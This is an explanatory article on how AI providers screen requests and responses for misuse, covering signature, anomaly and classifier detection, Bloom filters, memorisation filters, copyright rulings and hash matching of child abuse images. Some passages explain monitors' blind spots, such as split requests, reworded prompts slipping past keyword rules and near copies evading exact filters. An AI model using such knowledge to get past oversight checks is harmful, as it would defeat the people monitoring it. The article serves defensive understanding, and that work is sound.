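# Filtering AI responses, and signature-based and anomaly-based detection of misuse in AI traffic

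## What is inspected, and the main ways of detecting misuse

Companies that run AI models screen what people send to the models and what the models send back, both to keep harmful material from reaching anyone and to find customers who use the service for fraud, hacking or other things its terms forbid. A request is what a user or program sends, such as a question, a file or an instruction to write code. A response is what the model sends back, and the two together make up an exchange. Engineers call running a model after its training has ended "inference", and they call the stream of requests and responses, along with data such as account, time and length, "inference traffic".

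This screening works alongside the training that teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. A customer may not notice which of the two stopped a response. In Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, a page for programmers who use its Claude models, a refusal by the model and a block by a separate filter carry the same label, "refusal", and only a further field identifies the filter responsible. Providers want both because either can fail. Users sometimes find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, and a filter may still catch the model's response.

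### The path of a request

A request for help with malware (software that damages or takes over other people's computers), for example, might use wording the provider already has on file, use new wording, or be split into small pieces that many accounts send separately. How much of this a check can detect depends first on where the check is placed.

The earliest check runs before the model starts to write, and it can inspect the request, the conversation so far and anything else the model is about to read. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page for its Fable models, describes automated checks on every request that also cover web search results, files, stored memory and material from connected services, so a request can be blocked because of text the user never typed. Blocking at this point keeps the model from writing anything. But the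 check has to predict the answer from the question, which is difficult because a malware analyst and a malware author may ask nearly the same thing.

The next place to inspect is inside the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of computation before it produces each next piece of text. A probe is a very small classifier that reads these activations and can detect patterns that tend to come before harmful output. OpenAI has checks of this sort in two of its GPT-5.6 models, according to NeuralTrust, a security vendor that summarised the company's safety documentation. When the activations show signs of upcoming harmful content, the system pauses the response while a separate check determines whether to block or resume it. Only whoever runs the model has access to its activations, so customers who use the model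 over the internet cannot run these checks themselves.

Many chat services use streaming: they show a response piece by piece while the model is still writing it. A check that runs during streaming has the request and an unfinished response. It can cut off malware code partway, though the user keeps whatever has already appeared on the screen. (Under Anthropic's billing rules the customer also pays for it.)

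A check that runs after the response is complete can cover the whole exchange, including any code in the response, which gives it the best evidence for judging a single case. If the user has already received the response, the check can only affect what happens next. A provider can instead hold the response back until the check has finished, but this makes the user wait.

None of this helps much when a request arrives in pieces. To detect that, the provider needs account logs. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, an announcement of September 2026, argues that analysing each interaction alone and discarding it at once is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts. The company began keeping data for 30 days when it released Claude Fable 5 in June. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according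 to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models come with a new enterprise data retention policy*. With stored data, a detector can judge a window, which is a group of requests from one or more accounts, as a whole. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the storage hard to accept, so Anthropic let them keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, while its automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer's staff.

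The last place to inspect traffic is the customer's own network. An employer can record which machine called which AI service, when, and how much data it sent. It can read the text only if it decrypts the traffic or routes it through its own gateway. Unlike any single provider's logs, its records cover every AI provider that its people use over that network. A business that offers an AI application to the public can similarly inspect requests before they reach the application. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps Reference Architecture* describes a product that does this by finding the prompts inside incoming web requests and scoring them on the way to the model.

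### Signatures and anomalies

Two of the main ways of detecting misuse, signature-based and anomaly-based detection, come from intrusion detection, the branch of computer security that deals with spotting break-ins. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) is the classic description of the anomaly-based method. Denning hypothesised that anyone who exploits a weakness in a system will use the system abnormally, so a program that reads the activity records could find break-ins without advance information about the weakness. The program keeps profiles of normal behaviour, such as how often a person logs in, how many password attempts fail and how much computing a job uses, and compares each new measurement with the profile.

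One of Denning's statistical tests treats a measurement as abnormal if it lies more than *d* standard deviations from the average of past values (the standard deviation measures how widely values usually scatter). Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most 1/*d*² of normal measurements lie that far out, however the values are distributed. For *d* = 4, that is at most 62,500 in a million, but if the measurements follow a bell curve, the figure is about 63 in a million. The number of false alarms therefore depends heavily on how normal traffic behaves, which theory alone cannot determine.

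Scarfone and Mell's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes both Denning's approach and a simpler one, signature matching. A signature is a stored description of something already known to be bad. The handbook's example is an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment called "freepics.exe", which are characteristics of a known piece of malware. A signature for that filename does not match "freepics2.exe". In AI traffic, a signature may be a phrase, a text pattern, a stolen access key or a hash, which is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file.

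Signature matching would catch the malware request in its known wording with very little computation, but would probably miss it once reworded. It would also miss the request if it were split into pieces. Scarfone and Mell explain that a signature matcher processes each request without reference to earlier ones, so it cannot detect an attack made up of several events if none of them gives a clear sign by itself.

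Anomaly detection flags traffic that differs statistically from a record of normal use, the baseline. On the handbook's imaginary network, web activity averages 13% of bandwidth during working hours, and an alert goes out when the share climbs well above that. Nobody needs to have met the attack before, which is the method's great attraction. The drawbacks take up rather more of the handbook's space:

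- Building a baseline takes days or weeks, and any misuse going on in that time becomes part of "normal".
- A fixed baseline goes out of date, while one that updates itself can slowly absorb misuse.
- Rare but harmless events set off alerts, such as a maintenance job that moves large files once a month.
- An analyst who receives an alert often cannot tell what caused it.

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson generalised from problems like these to explain why machine-learning anomaly detectors for networks were widely researched but rarely used in practice. They argued that machine learning is good at recognising more of what it already has examples of, as in spam filtering, whereas anomaly detection requires finding something new with examples of only ordinary activity. Ordinary network activity is itself hard to define, because traffic volumes, connection lengths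 and the mix of applications vary widely over short periods even without an attack. When a detector correctly flags something as unusual, a person still has to work out whether it is harmful, and false alarms take up that person's time. Sommer and Paxson recommended narrow detectors, each aimed at a particular threat that its builders understood.

Sommer and Paxson were writing about computer networks, and their argument applies more strongly to the content of AI requests than to their volume. What people ask a model varies at least as much as network traffic, and a request unlike any other is far more likely to be eccentric than criminal. The number of requests an account makes in an hour is steadier, so a departure from it means more, although a company launching a product will also produce a spike. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions spikes in account activity,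 compared with typical use, among the signs that help its threat-intelligence staff identify suspicious activity, and the staff also draw on outside reports about threats. This treats an anomaly as a lead for an investigator, which is about as much weight as Sommer and Paxson's argument supports. The malware request would seldom stand out statistically on its own, however its author worded it, but a burst of related requests from many accounts might.

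### Trained classifiers

The third method is the classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to score how likely a text or image is to belong to a category, such as harmful content. A language model that does this for another model, whether it was trained to or only instructed to, is called a guard model. Anthropic uses both kinds, and its guard models are versions of Claude.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revised one of its classifiers. Staff rewrote the rules for what to block and allow, describing the harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They created new training data from those rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged dangerous material.

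Like a list of signatures, a classifier depends on people who already know the harm, since somebody has to write the rule and supply the examples. Like an anomaly detector, it produces a statistical score and can respond to wording that nobody has seen before, so it is the method best placed to detect the reworded malware request. Cloudflare makes the same point about attempts to manipulate AI applications, saying that no regex (a formula for matching strings of text) can identify them because users can phrase them in too many ways. Cloudflare sells the alternative, but it is right about text patterns, which match characters rather than meaning. A classifier can easily miss a kind of harm that nobody thought to label, and anomaly detection is the only one of the three methods designed to help with that.

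Large providers use all three. Anthropic compares hashes of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material, runs several classifiers at once, and compares account activity with typical use. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers for text, images and audio, alongside blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks abuse images. Providers can also arrange checks in a cascade, in which a check that needs little compute covers all traffic and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more. According to NeuralTrust, OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6 works this way, with a fast classifier that picks out biology and cybersecurity content and a slower reasoning model that evaluates the response.

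The remaining case is the malware request split into pieces, each of which would probably get a low score from a classifier as well. A larger window helps, and more than one method can use it. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for problems that show only in aggregate, which amounts to classifying an account's history instead of one exchange. An anomaly detector could examine many accounts together and flag a group whose activity is unusually alike. Providers have the same difficulty with distillation campaigns, in which someone collects a model's responses on a large scale to train a competing model, against the owner's terms, because any one exchange may be innocent.

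### Counting hits and mistakes

Classifiers and anomaly detectors produce scores, so someone must choose a threshold, the score above which the detector flags an item. Some scales run the other way. On Cloudflare's, a score below 20 indicates an attack. The invented counts below are for a detector that has checked 10,000 exchanges.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
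| Harmless | 110 | 9,790 | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here 100 of 10,000 exchanges, or 1%. The detection rate is the share of harmful exchanges that the detector flags, 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, 110 of 9,900, or about 1.1%. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, 90 of 200, or 45%. More than half the flags fall on innocent users, even though the detector flags only about one in ninety harmless exchanges. Precision would be even lower if misuse were rarer.

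Lowering the threshold catches some of the ten missed cases but adds to the 110 false alarms. Scarfone and Mell observed that many organisations accept the extra false alarms, even though analysts must spend time reviewing them. In AI services, false alarms also affect users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", and that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. After Amazon researchers found a way past the model's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

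An alternative to moving the threshold is to build a better classifier that separates the two groups more cleanly. The biology update of August 2026 reduced biology-related interventions by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic reported that the new version still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research content but did not give a rate, so it is harder to say how much the update reduced detection, if at all.

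### What can follow a flag

A flag may have no effect that the user notices. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity prompts into those to allow, those to monitor and those to block. The company can also steer a response. If a classifier suspects that a user wants malware or spam, the system adds to the standing instructions that the model follows when it answers.

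When the system blocks a request, it refuses before the model has written anything or stops the response midway. Fable models often use a fallback instead, in which the system sends the flagged request to a less capable model. A request to build malware goes to Claude Opus 4.8, and one about virology goes to Opus 5. The user gets a notice, and a label shows which model answered. The fallback model has its own safety systems and may block the request again. Users of the Claude apps can switch fallback off, in which case the conversation pauses when a request is flagged. Developers who use Anthropic's API have to switch fallback on. There is no fallback for attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning.

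Other measures apply to the account. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily limit a customer's access to the model while it reviews suspicious activity, if signals of that activity pass certain thresholds. Human reviewers can confirm misuse or clear a false alarm, and under Anthropic's arrangement for businesses, the customer's own employees do the review. The more severe measures are warnings, suspensions and account closures. OpenAI lets users request a review of any of these. Anthropic offers a review even to members of an organisation it has put on hold for unusual activity, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

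Appeals give a rough idea of how often account bans, the most severe enforcement step, are mistaken. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 banned accounts, 35,000 appeals and about 1,000 reversals for the first half of 2025, so roughly 3% of appeals succeeded and 0.15% of bans were reversed. Neither figure is a false-positive rate, because the data leave out harmless accounts that Anthropic did not ban, and users banned by mistake may open an account elsewhere instead of appealing.

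## Matching text and images against known bad content

The type of signature a filter stores determines how much a request can differ from a known one and still match. A hash of the whole text matches only identical text, a list of phrases matches any text that contains them, and a comparison of meanings can match text with entirely different words. The looser methods catch more reworded requests, but they also match more innocent text.

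### Exact hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a text or file of any size into a number of fixed length, which is 256 bits for SHA-256. Identical inputs always give the same hash, but changing a single letter flips about half of the hash's bits. A filter stores the hashes of known bad items, computes the hash of each new item and looks it up in the list. With a suitable index, the lookup takes about as long for a billion stored hashes as for a thousand.

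Accidental matches practically never happen. With a billion 256-bit hashes on the list, the chance that an unrelated file matches one of them is about 1 in 10⁶⁸. But adding a single space to a text prevents a match. Programs can normalise text before hashing, for example by converting it to lower case and collapsing repeated spaces. This removes differences in formatting but not in wording.

Exact hashes therefore suit things that people pass around unaltered, such as malware files. PromptIntel is a database of abusive prompts. In a worked example from dogesec, a maker of threat-intelligence software, one PromptIntel entry lists the SHA-256 hashes of six malware files next to the prompt, so someone who finds one of those files can trace it back to the prompt. Exact hashes are much less useful for written requests, which their authors can reword in a minute.

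### Word lists and regular expressions

A word list matches a stored word or phrase regardless of context. A regular expression, or regex, matches any string that fits a pattern. One for payment cards might match any sixteen digits, with or without spaces between groups of four. Many harmless numbers also have sixteen digits, but the last digit of a card number is a checksum, and a program that tests it can rule out about nine in ten chance matches. Access keys often have a fixed format too, so a regex can find one that has leaked into a prompt.

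Long lists raise a practical problem. A filter with 10,000 phrases that tries each of them at every position of a 3,000-character response makes 30 million attempts. Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick of Bell Labs published a much faster method in 1975, in *Efficient String Matching*, which finds all the phrases in one pass over the text. Their example uses the words "he", "she", "his" and "hers":

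1. The program arranges the words in a tree with one letter per branch, so that words with the same beginning share a path. "He" and "hers" share their first two letters.
2. It adds a failure link to each point in the tree. The link leads to the longest ending of the letters read so far that is also the beginning of a listed word. From "she", it leads to "he".
3. It reads the text letter by letter, moving along the branches and taking a failure link whenever no branch fits.

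Given the text "ushers", the program ignores the "u" and follows "s", "h", "e". At that point it reports "she" and also "he", because the failure link shows that one word ends inside the other. No branch for "r" leads on from "she", so the program takes the link to "he", continues through "her" and reports "hers". It never goes back to reread a letter. Aho and Corasick proved that the number of moves is less than twice the number of characters, however many words are on the list, so the 3,000-character response needs fewer than 6,000 moves. (Reporting the matches takes extra time if there are a great many of them.)

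Word lists miss synonyms, misspellings and translations. They also match innocent uses of listed words, which is at least as troublesome. In late 2024, ChatGPT broke off its responses whenever it was about to write "David Mayer", a name many people share. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

Mistakes of this kind can also affect some groups more than others. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge and colleagues examined a list of "bad words" that Google's researchers had used to clean C4, a collection of web pages for training language models. The list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against about 6% of those in White-aligned English. That filter was used on training data, but a list applied to live responses compares words in the same way.

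Blocklists are still useful for terms that have few innocent uses. OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind* suggests that teams that already have basic protections also block keywords and web addresses connected with child abuse material.

### Overlapping word sequences

A phrase list works when somebody can choose phrases in advance that identify the content. This isn't practical for a whole novel, because any page might appear in a response. Filters usually store every run of *n* consecutive words in the book instead, called an *n*-gram. With *n* = 10, the first *n*-gram covers words 1 to 10, the second covers words 2 to 11, and so on. The filter splits the response into *n*-grams in the same way and checks whether each one is stored.

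A copied passage of 50 words contains 41 such runs. Changing one word in the middle destroys ten of them and leaves 31, so the filter still finds the passage. A paraphrase, which changes at least one word in every ten, leaves none. To express the amount of copying as a score, a program can calculate containment, a measure that Andrei Broder described in 1997:

containment = (runs in the response that also occur in the protected text) ÷ (all runs in the response)

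A 209-word response has 200 runs of ten words. If 41 of them appear in the novel, containment is 20.5%. But a serious case can still score low, because the same copied passage in a response ten times as long would score about 2%. Copying filters therefore often look for the longest unbroken match instead.

If *n* is too small, the filter catches ordinary phrases. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni et al., 2024) found that as much as 15% of what popular chat models wrote for everyday tasks consisted of stretches of at least 50 characters that also appear on the internet. Fifty characters is eight to ten words, so a filter that covered the whole web at that length would constantly interrupt people making legitimate requests. Requiring longer matches avoids this but misses short or lightly edited quotations.

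Storage is the other difficulty, because a text yields almost as many runs of words as it has words. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes a way to keep only some of them without leaving gaps. The program computes a hash of every run, slides a frame over the list of hashes, and keeps the smallest hash in each frame. Two copies of the same passage produce the same smallest hashes, so they still match. With runs of ten words and frames of 20 hashes, the method finds every shared passage of at least 29 words while storing, on average, about one hash in ten.

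### Bloom filters

A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970, saves memory differently. It is a row of *m* bits that all start at 0. To add a word sequence, the program puts it through *k* hash functions, each of which picks one position in the row, and sets those positions to 1. To look up a sequence, it computes the same *k* positions. If any of them holds a 0, the sequence is not in the set. If all hold a 1, the sequence is probably in the set, though other sequences may have set the same bits between them.

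The rate of these false matches is easy to estimate. Adding *n* sequences (*n* now counts stored items, not words) sets a bit *kn* times, at more or less random positions. The chance that a particular bit is still 0 afterwards is (1 − 1/*m*)^(*kn*), which is very close to e^(−*kn*/*m*). A false match needs all *k* positions to hold a 1, so its probability is

(1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*

With ten bits per stored item and *k* = 7, the exponent *kn*/*m* is 0.7. That leaves 49.7% of the bits at 0 and 50.3% at 1, and 0.503 to the seventh power is about 0.8%.

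An error rate of 0.82% per lookup is too high for a filter that checks every run of ten words in a response. A response of 509 words contains 500 such runs, and the probability that none of them produces a false match is 0.9918 to the power of 500, or about 1.6%. The filter would therefore wrongly match about 98% of entirely original responses of that length.

More memory solves the problem quickly:

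| Bits per item | Hash functions | False matches per lookup | Original responses wrongly matched (500 lookups) | Memory for a billion sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.8% | 98% | 1.25 GB |
| 20 | 14 | 0.007% | 3.3% | 2.5 GB |
| 30 | 21 | 0.00006% | 0.03% | 3.75 GB |

A designer short of memory can keep the smallest filter and require three consecutive runs to match before acting. Three independent errors, each with a 0.8% chance, are as unlikely as one error in the largest filter, so about 0.03% of responses are again wrongly matched. However, a match now requires twelve copied words instead of ten. Another option is to look up each hit in a complete index, which takes longer but also identifies the source. A Bloom filter cannot do this because it stores no text or titles.

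### Filters against verbatim copying

Language models memorise parts of their training text and can reproduce some of it word for word. This exposes providers to copyright claims and can reveal personal details from the training data.

GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the user types, has had a filter against such copying since 2022. According to GitHub's documentation, the filter compares each suggestion and some of the surrounding code, about 150 characters in total, with an index of public code on GitHub. Customers can block matching suggestions or allow them, and if they allow them, Copilot can show links to the matching files and their licences. GitHub says that matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. *LiCoEval* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a different method and found a roughly similar rate, with between 0.9% and 2% of the code from the better models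 strikingly similar to existing open-source programs.

Customers also have a financial reason to leave these filters on. In September 2023, Microsoft, which owns GitHub, promised to defend commercial customers of its Copilot products against copyright claims over the output if they use the built-in guardrails and content filters.

*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), by Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, is the classic study of the method's limits. It describes a filter that runs while the model writes. Before each new token (a word or piece of a word) was accepted, the program checked the sequence it would complete against a Bloom filter of training text. If the sequence matched, the model had to pick another token. This prevented exact copying of the stored sequences and took little computation, but the models still produced passages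 that any reader would recognise as copies, with small differences in wording or style. Copilot's filter let such near copies through as well. An exact filter can also reveal what is on its list. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by Debenedetti and colleagues, points out that when a filter blocks a passage, this is evidence that the passage was in the training data.

American courts have still given output filters some weight. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on the authors' books was fair use, which US copyright law allows without a license. He noted that Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to block infringing text, and that the authors did not allege that any had reached users. If they had, he wrote, this would be a different case. Anthropic later agreed to pay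 $1.5 billion over the pirated copies in its library, but the settlement does not release claims about its models' outputs.

Other agreements deal with filters directly. In January 2025 the court in *Concord v. Anthropic*, a suit by music publishers, approved a stipulation that requires Anthropic to keep its guardrails against reproducing song lyrics and apply them to new models. Anthropic must also investigate failures that the publishers report. Universal Music's October 2025 settlement with Udio, a song-generation service, included fingerprinting and filtering of the service's output.

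Two European courts disagreed in November 2025 about whether an AI model can itself be an unlawful copy of its training material, which determines how much legal exposure a filter can remove. On 4 November, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model that does not store copies of its training pictures is not an "infringing copy". Getty had already dropped its claim about the model's outputs, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts at issue. On 11 November, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI. It held that ChatGPT's reproduction of the lyrics of nine songs infringed copyright, that OpenAI and not the user was responsible, and that the memorised lyrics inside the model were already unlawful copies. On the London court's reasoning, a filter that stops every copied response removes most of the legal exposure.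 Under the Munich ruling, substantial exposure remains because the model still contains the lyrics.

Studies from the same period suggest that a lot of text remains for the filters to catch. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few books almost completely, including the first Harry Potter novel, but little of most books. Anyone can download that model and run it without a filter. Commercial services have safeguards, but *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering long near-verbatim passages of books from four of them, with results ranging from about 4% of the first Harry Potter novel to nearly all of it. The models in that study date from 2025 and providers have since replaced them, so the figures are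 better evidence of how widely safeguards differed than of how any current service performs.

### Similarity of meaning

Near copies and paraphrases call for a comparison that does not depend on exact words. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, that a trained model computes from a text in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The filter stores the embeddings of known bad texts, computes the embedding of each new one, and measures how closely the two point in the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

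similarity = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| |**b**|)

Here **a** · **b** means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, and |**a**| and |**b**| are the lengths of the lists when drawn as arrows. For embeddings with only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Any pair that scores above a chosen threshold counts as a match.

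This is the first of the methods that would probably catch the reworded malware request. It still depends on stored examples, so a request for a kind of malware unlike any of them may fall below the threshold. It may also miss a harmful paragraph in a long, otherwise harmless document, because a single embedding has to represent the whole text. Filters can reduce that problem by embedding long texts one passage at a time.

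Matching by embedding makes innocent matches harder to avoid. A question about how to write ransomware and one about how to remove it share a topic and most of their vocabulary, so their embeddings are likely to be close. Matches are also harder to explain, because a reviewer can see which stored text was nearest but not which words made it the nearest.

### Shared rules for abusive prompts

Security teams have long exchanged "indicators of compromise", traces of known attacks such as file hashes and the internet addresses of malicious servers. Thomas Roccia, a security researcher who publishes as fr0gger, has extended the idea to "indicators of prompt compromise", which are prompts and prompt patterns that point to abuse of an AI model. His project page *NOVA* describes an open-source system for detecting them, with rules that resemble those of YARA, a widely used language for writing malware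 signatures.

A NOVA rule can contain three kinds of test. Keywords are exact phrases or regular expressions. Semantic patterns are short descriptions that the program compares with the prompt by meaning, each with its own threshold. The third kind is a plain-English question about the prompt, which a language model answers. A final line, the condition, combines the tests with "and" and "or".

The PromptIntel entry with the six malware hashes includes such a rule. It is meant to detect requests for a program that takes commands over a network connection and runs them, a common component of malware. The condition in dogesec's copy of the rule comes to this:

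- the prompt contains the word "socket" (a programmer's term for one end of a network connection);
- **and** it contains at least one of "receive_command", "subprocess" and "connection";
- **and** it contains "execute" or "send";
- **and** either its meaning is close to one of two stored descriptions, or a language model judges that it asks for this kind of program.

The first three lines of the rule are a conventional signature. They would match a lot of legitimate network programming, so the fourth line uses a language model to pick out the dangerous requests. That step is classification rather than matching, even though an analyst can write it in one line and share it like any other signature. Unlike a keyword match, its result can vary from one language model to another.

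dogesec argues that NOVA rules continue to work when attackers paraphrase, because they include the semantic and model-judged tests. Whether that holds depends on the condition. In this rule "and" joins the keywords to everything else, so a prompt that never mentions a socket does not match, however clear its meaning. The sample rule on the fr0gger page joins all three kinds of test with "or", and a rule like that does survive paraphrase, but any mistake by the loosest test then becomes a false alarm for the whole rule. An author has to choose between these weaknesses or balance them with a more complicated condition.

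The quality of the underlying examples varies too. SecurityBreak's *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn’t See Coming!* (2025), a post by Roccia, starts from a report in which Anthropic described four cases of misuse of Claude, including a recruitment scam and a beginner building malware. The report did not include the prompts, so Roccia used AI models to help guess them and wrote rules to match. He acknowledges that they rest mainly on assumptions. One guessed prompt for the recruitment scam asks the model to make a job posting sound professional and like native English, which thousands of honest employers probably ask for every week. Unlike a conventional signature, a rule built on that prompt is based on a suspicion about scammers rather than a record of something an attacker did.

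To pass such rules between organisations, dogesec converts PromptIntel entries into STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information. Each entry becomes a bundle that links the prompt, the NOVA rule, the rule's author, any malware hashes and any suspected attacker. Existing security software can store and search the bundle, but it needs NOVA to run the rule. The conversion fills STIX's "confidence" field with the average rating from PromptIntel's users. The entry in the example has a rating of 0 because nobody has rated it, but a recipient could easily take the 0 to mean that the rule was judged worthless.

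dogesec also points out that a prompt may be harmless in one system and dangerous in another, depending on what the system has permission to do. A request to list all customer records matters little to a chatbot without access to any. Shared rules cannot take account of this, so each organisation has to decide which of them apply to its own systems.

### Known images of child abuse

Matching can work well on images that are already known. Child sexual abuse material is illegal to possess in most countries, and the same pictures circulate for years. An exact hash no longer matches once someone resizes a picture, so services use perceptual hashes, which change only a little when the picture does. OpenAI's guide for developers recommends several systems, including Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ, and says the technique can identify known material even after someone has resized or compressed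 the file.

Meta has published the workings of PDQ:

1. The program converts the picture to shades of grey and shrinks it to 64 by 64 points.
2. It expresses the result as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and keeps the strengths of 256 of the coarsest. These capture the overall arrangement of light and dark and ignore fine detail.
3. It writes a 1 for each strength above the median and a 0 for each one below, which gives a hash of 256 bits.

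To compare two pictures, the program counts the bits in which their hashes differ. Unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of the 256 bits, and Meta suggests treating a difference of 31 or less as a match. Compressing or resizing a picture usually changes only a few bits, but changing its composition, such as by heavy cropping, can change enough to prevent a match. Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the documentation for a commercial service, describes a similar measure, a distance returned with each match that indicates how much the submitted picture differs from the one on file.

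Online services get lists of hashes from specialist organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* says the company matches content against material its own child safety team has flagged and against a vetted library from Thorn, a nonprofit that develops child-protection software.

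Hash matching works only after someone has found an image, confirmed what it shows and added its hash to a list. A newly generated image has no earlier copy, and its hash will be no closer to the listed ones than that of any other new image. Hashing becomes useful only once the image starts to circulate. NCMEC now keeps a list of hashes for AI-generated abuse material, which can stop such an image from being uploaded again but can't stop the first upload.

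### OpenAI's image classifier

New images therefore require a classifier, which judges the picture itself. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five on the market, with Thorn's and Google's making up the overwhelming majority of those that platforms disclose using. It also says that developers have little incentive to publish rigorous evaluations. The training data is illegal to possess, which keeps most potential competitors out.

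On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released another classifier, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. It gives a separate signal for whether an abusive image may be AI-generated, and OpenAI says it is the first widely available classifier to do so. OpenAI also published a model card (OpenAI, 2026), which describes how the model was built and how well it performs. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, describe publishing the card as a rare move in their field. A partnership with NCMEC allowed OpenAI to train and test the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases.

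In the offline tests, on images with known labels, the main signal flagged 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, and between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that if the test images are representative, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. They expect other classifiers to have similar gaps, but nobody can check because the other developers do not publish model cards. They also note that US racial categories are a poor measure of physical appearance, which makes the cause of the disparity harder to find.

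OpenAI also evaluated the classifier on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports an estimate that it would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, and that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse. The last figure follows from the other two. In a hypothetical case where the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 300 were abusive, the new one would flag 520, including the same 300, and precision would rise from 30% to 58%. Since precision cannot exceed 100%, if it nearly doubled in OpenAI's evaluation, at most about half of the old tool's flags can have been correct.

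Three companies tried the classifier before its release. At fal, which runs image-generation models for developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, a video-generation company, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, which sells content-review software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

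These numbers measure different things, so ranking them would be a mistake. fal's figure is the precision of only its classifier's most confident flags. A ban depends on a company's policy as well as on what the image shows. SafetyKit's figure is a detection rate. Even two precision figures from different services would be hard to compare, because precision falls as abusive images become rarer. Suppose a classifier flags 85% of abusive images and 0.1% of harmless ones. If one upload in 1,000 is abusive, 46% of its flags are correct. If one in 100,000 is abusive, less than 1% of its flags are correct.

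This is one reason the classifier comes with conditions. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that an organisation can use it for free if OpenAI approves its application, and that approval requires a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST, a nonprofit that builds open-source safety tools, has added the classifier to its review software alongside perceptual hashing. Hashing handles known images, so the classifier and human reviewers are needed mainly for new ones.

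### Accuracy, sharing and delay

Matching raises few false alarms for each item it checks, but when the targeted material is rare, false alarms can still make up a large share of the matches. In 2022 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, drew attention to figures from LinkedIn, which uses PhotoDNA. In the second half of 2021, LinkedIn reported 75 accounts to European authorities over files that matched known abuse material, but manual review confirmed the material in only 31 of those cases. A wrong match may come from the hash or from an image wrongly included in the list, so automatic penalties are risky even with the stricter methods.

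A wrong match is easy to investigate because a reviewer can compare the flagged item with the entry it matched. A customer who asks why a filter blocked a response can get a specific answer, such as the title of a song or a line in a public code file. Looser matching methods make this harder, and a bare Bloom filter offers no such advantage because it doesn't record which entry matched.

Organisations can also share signatures, so when one finds an abusive image, thousands of others can block it without receiving the picture. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme in which technology companies exchange signals about child exploitation across their platforms. Sharing also spreads errors, so a harmless picture wrongly added to a shared list can cause trouble for its owner on every service that uses the list.

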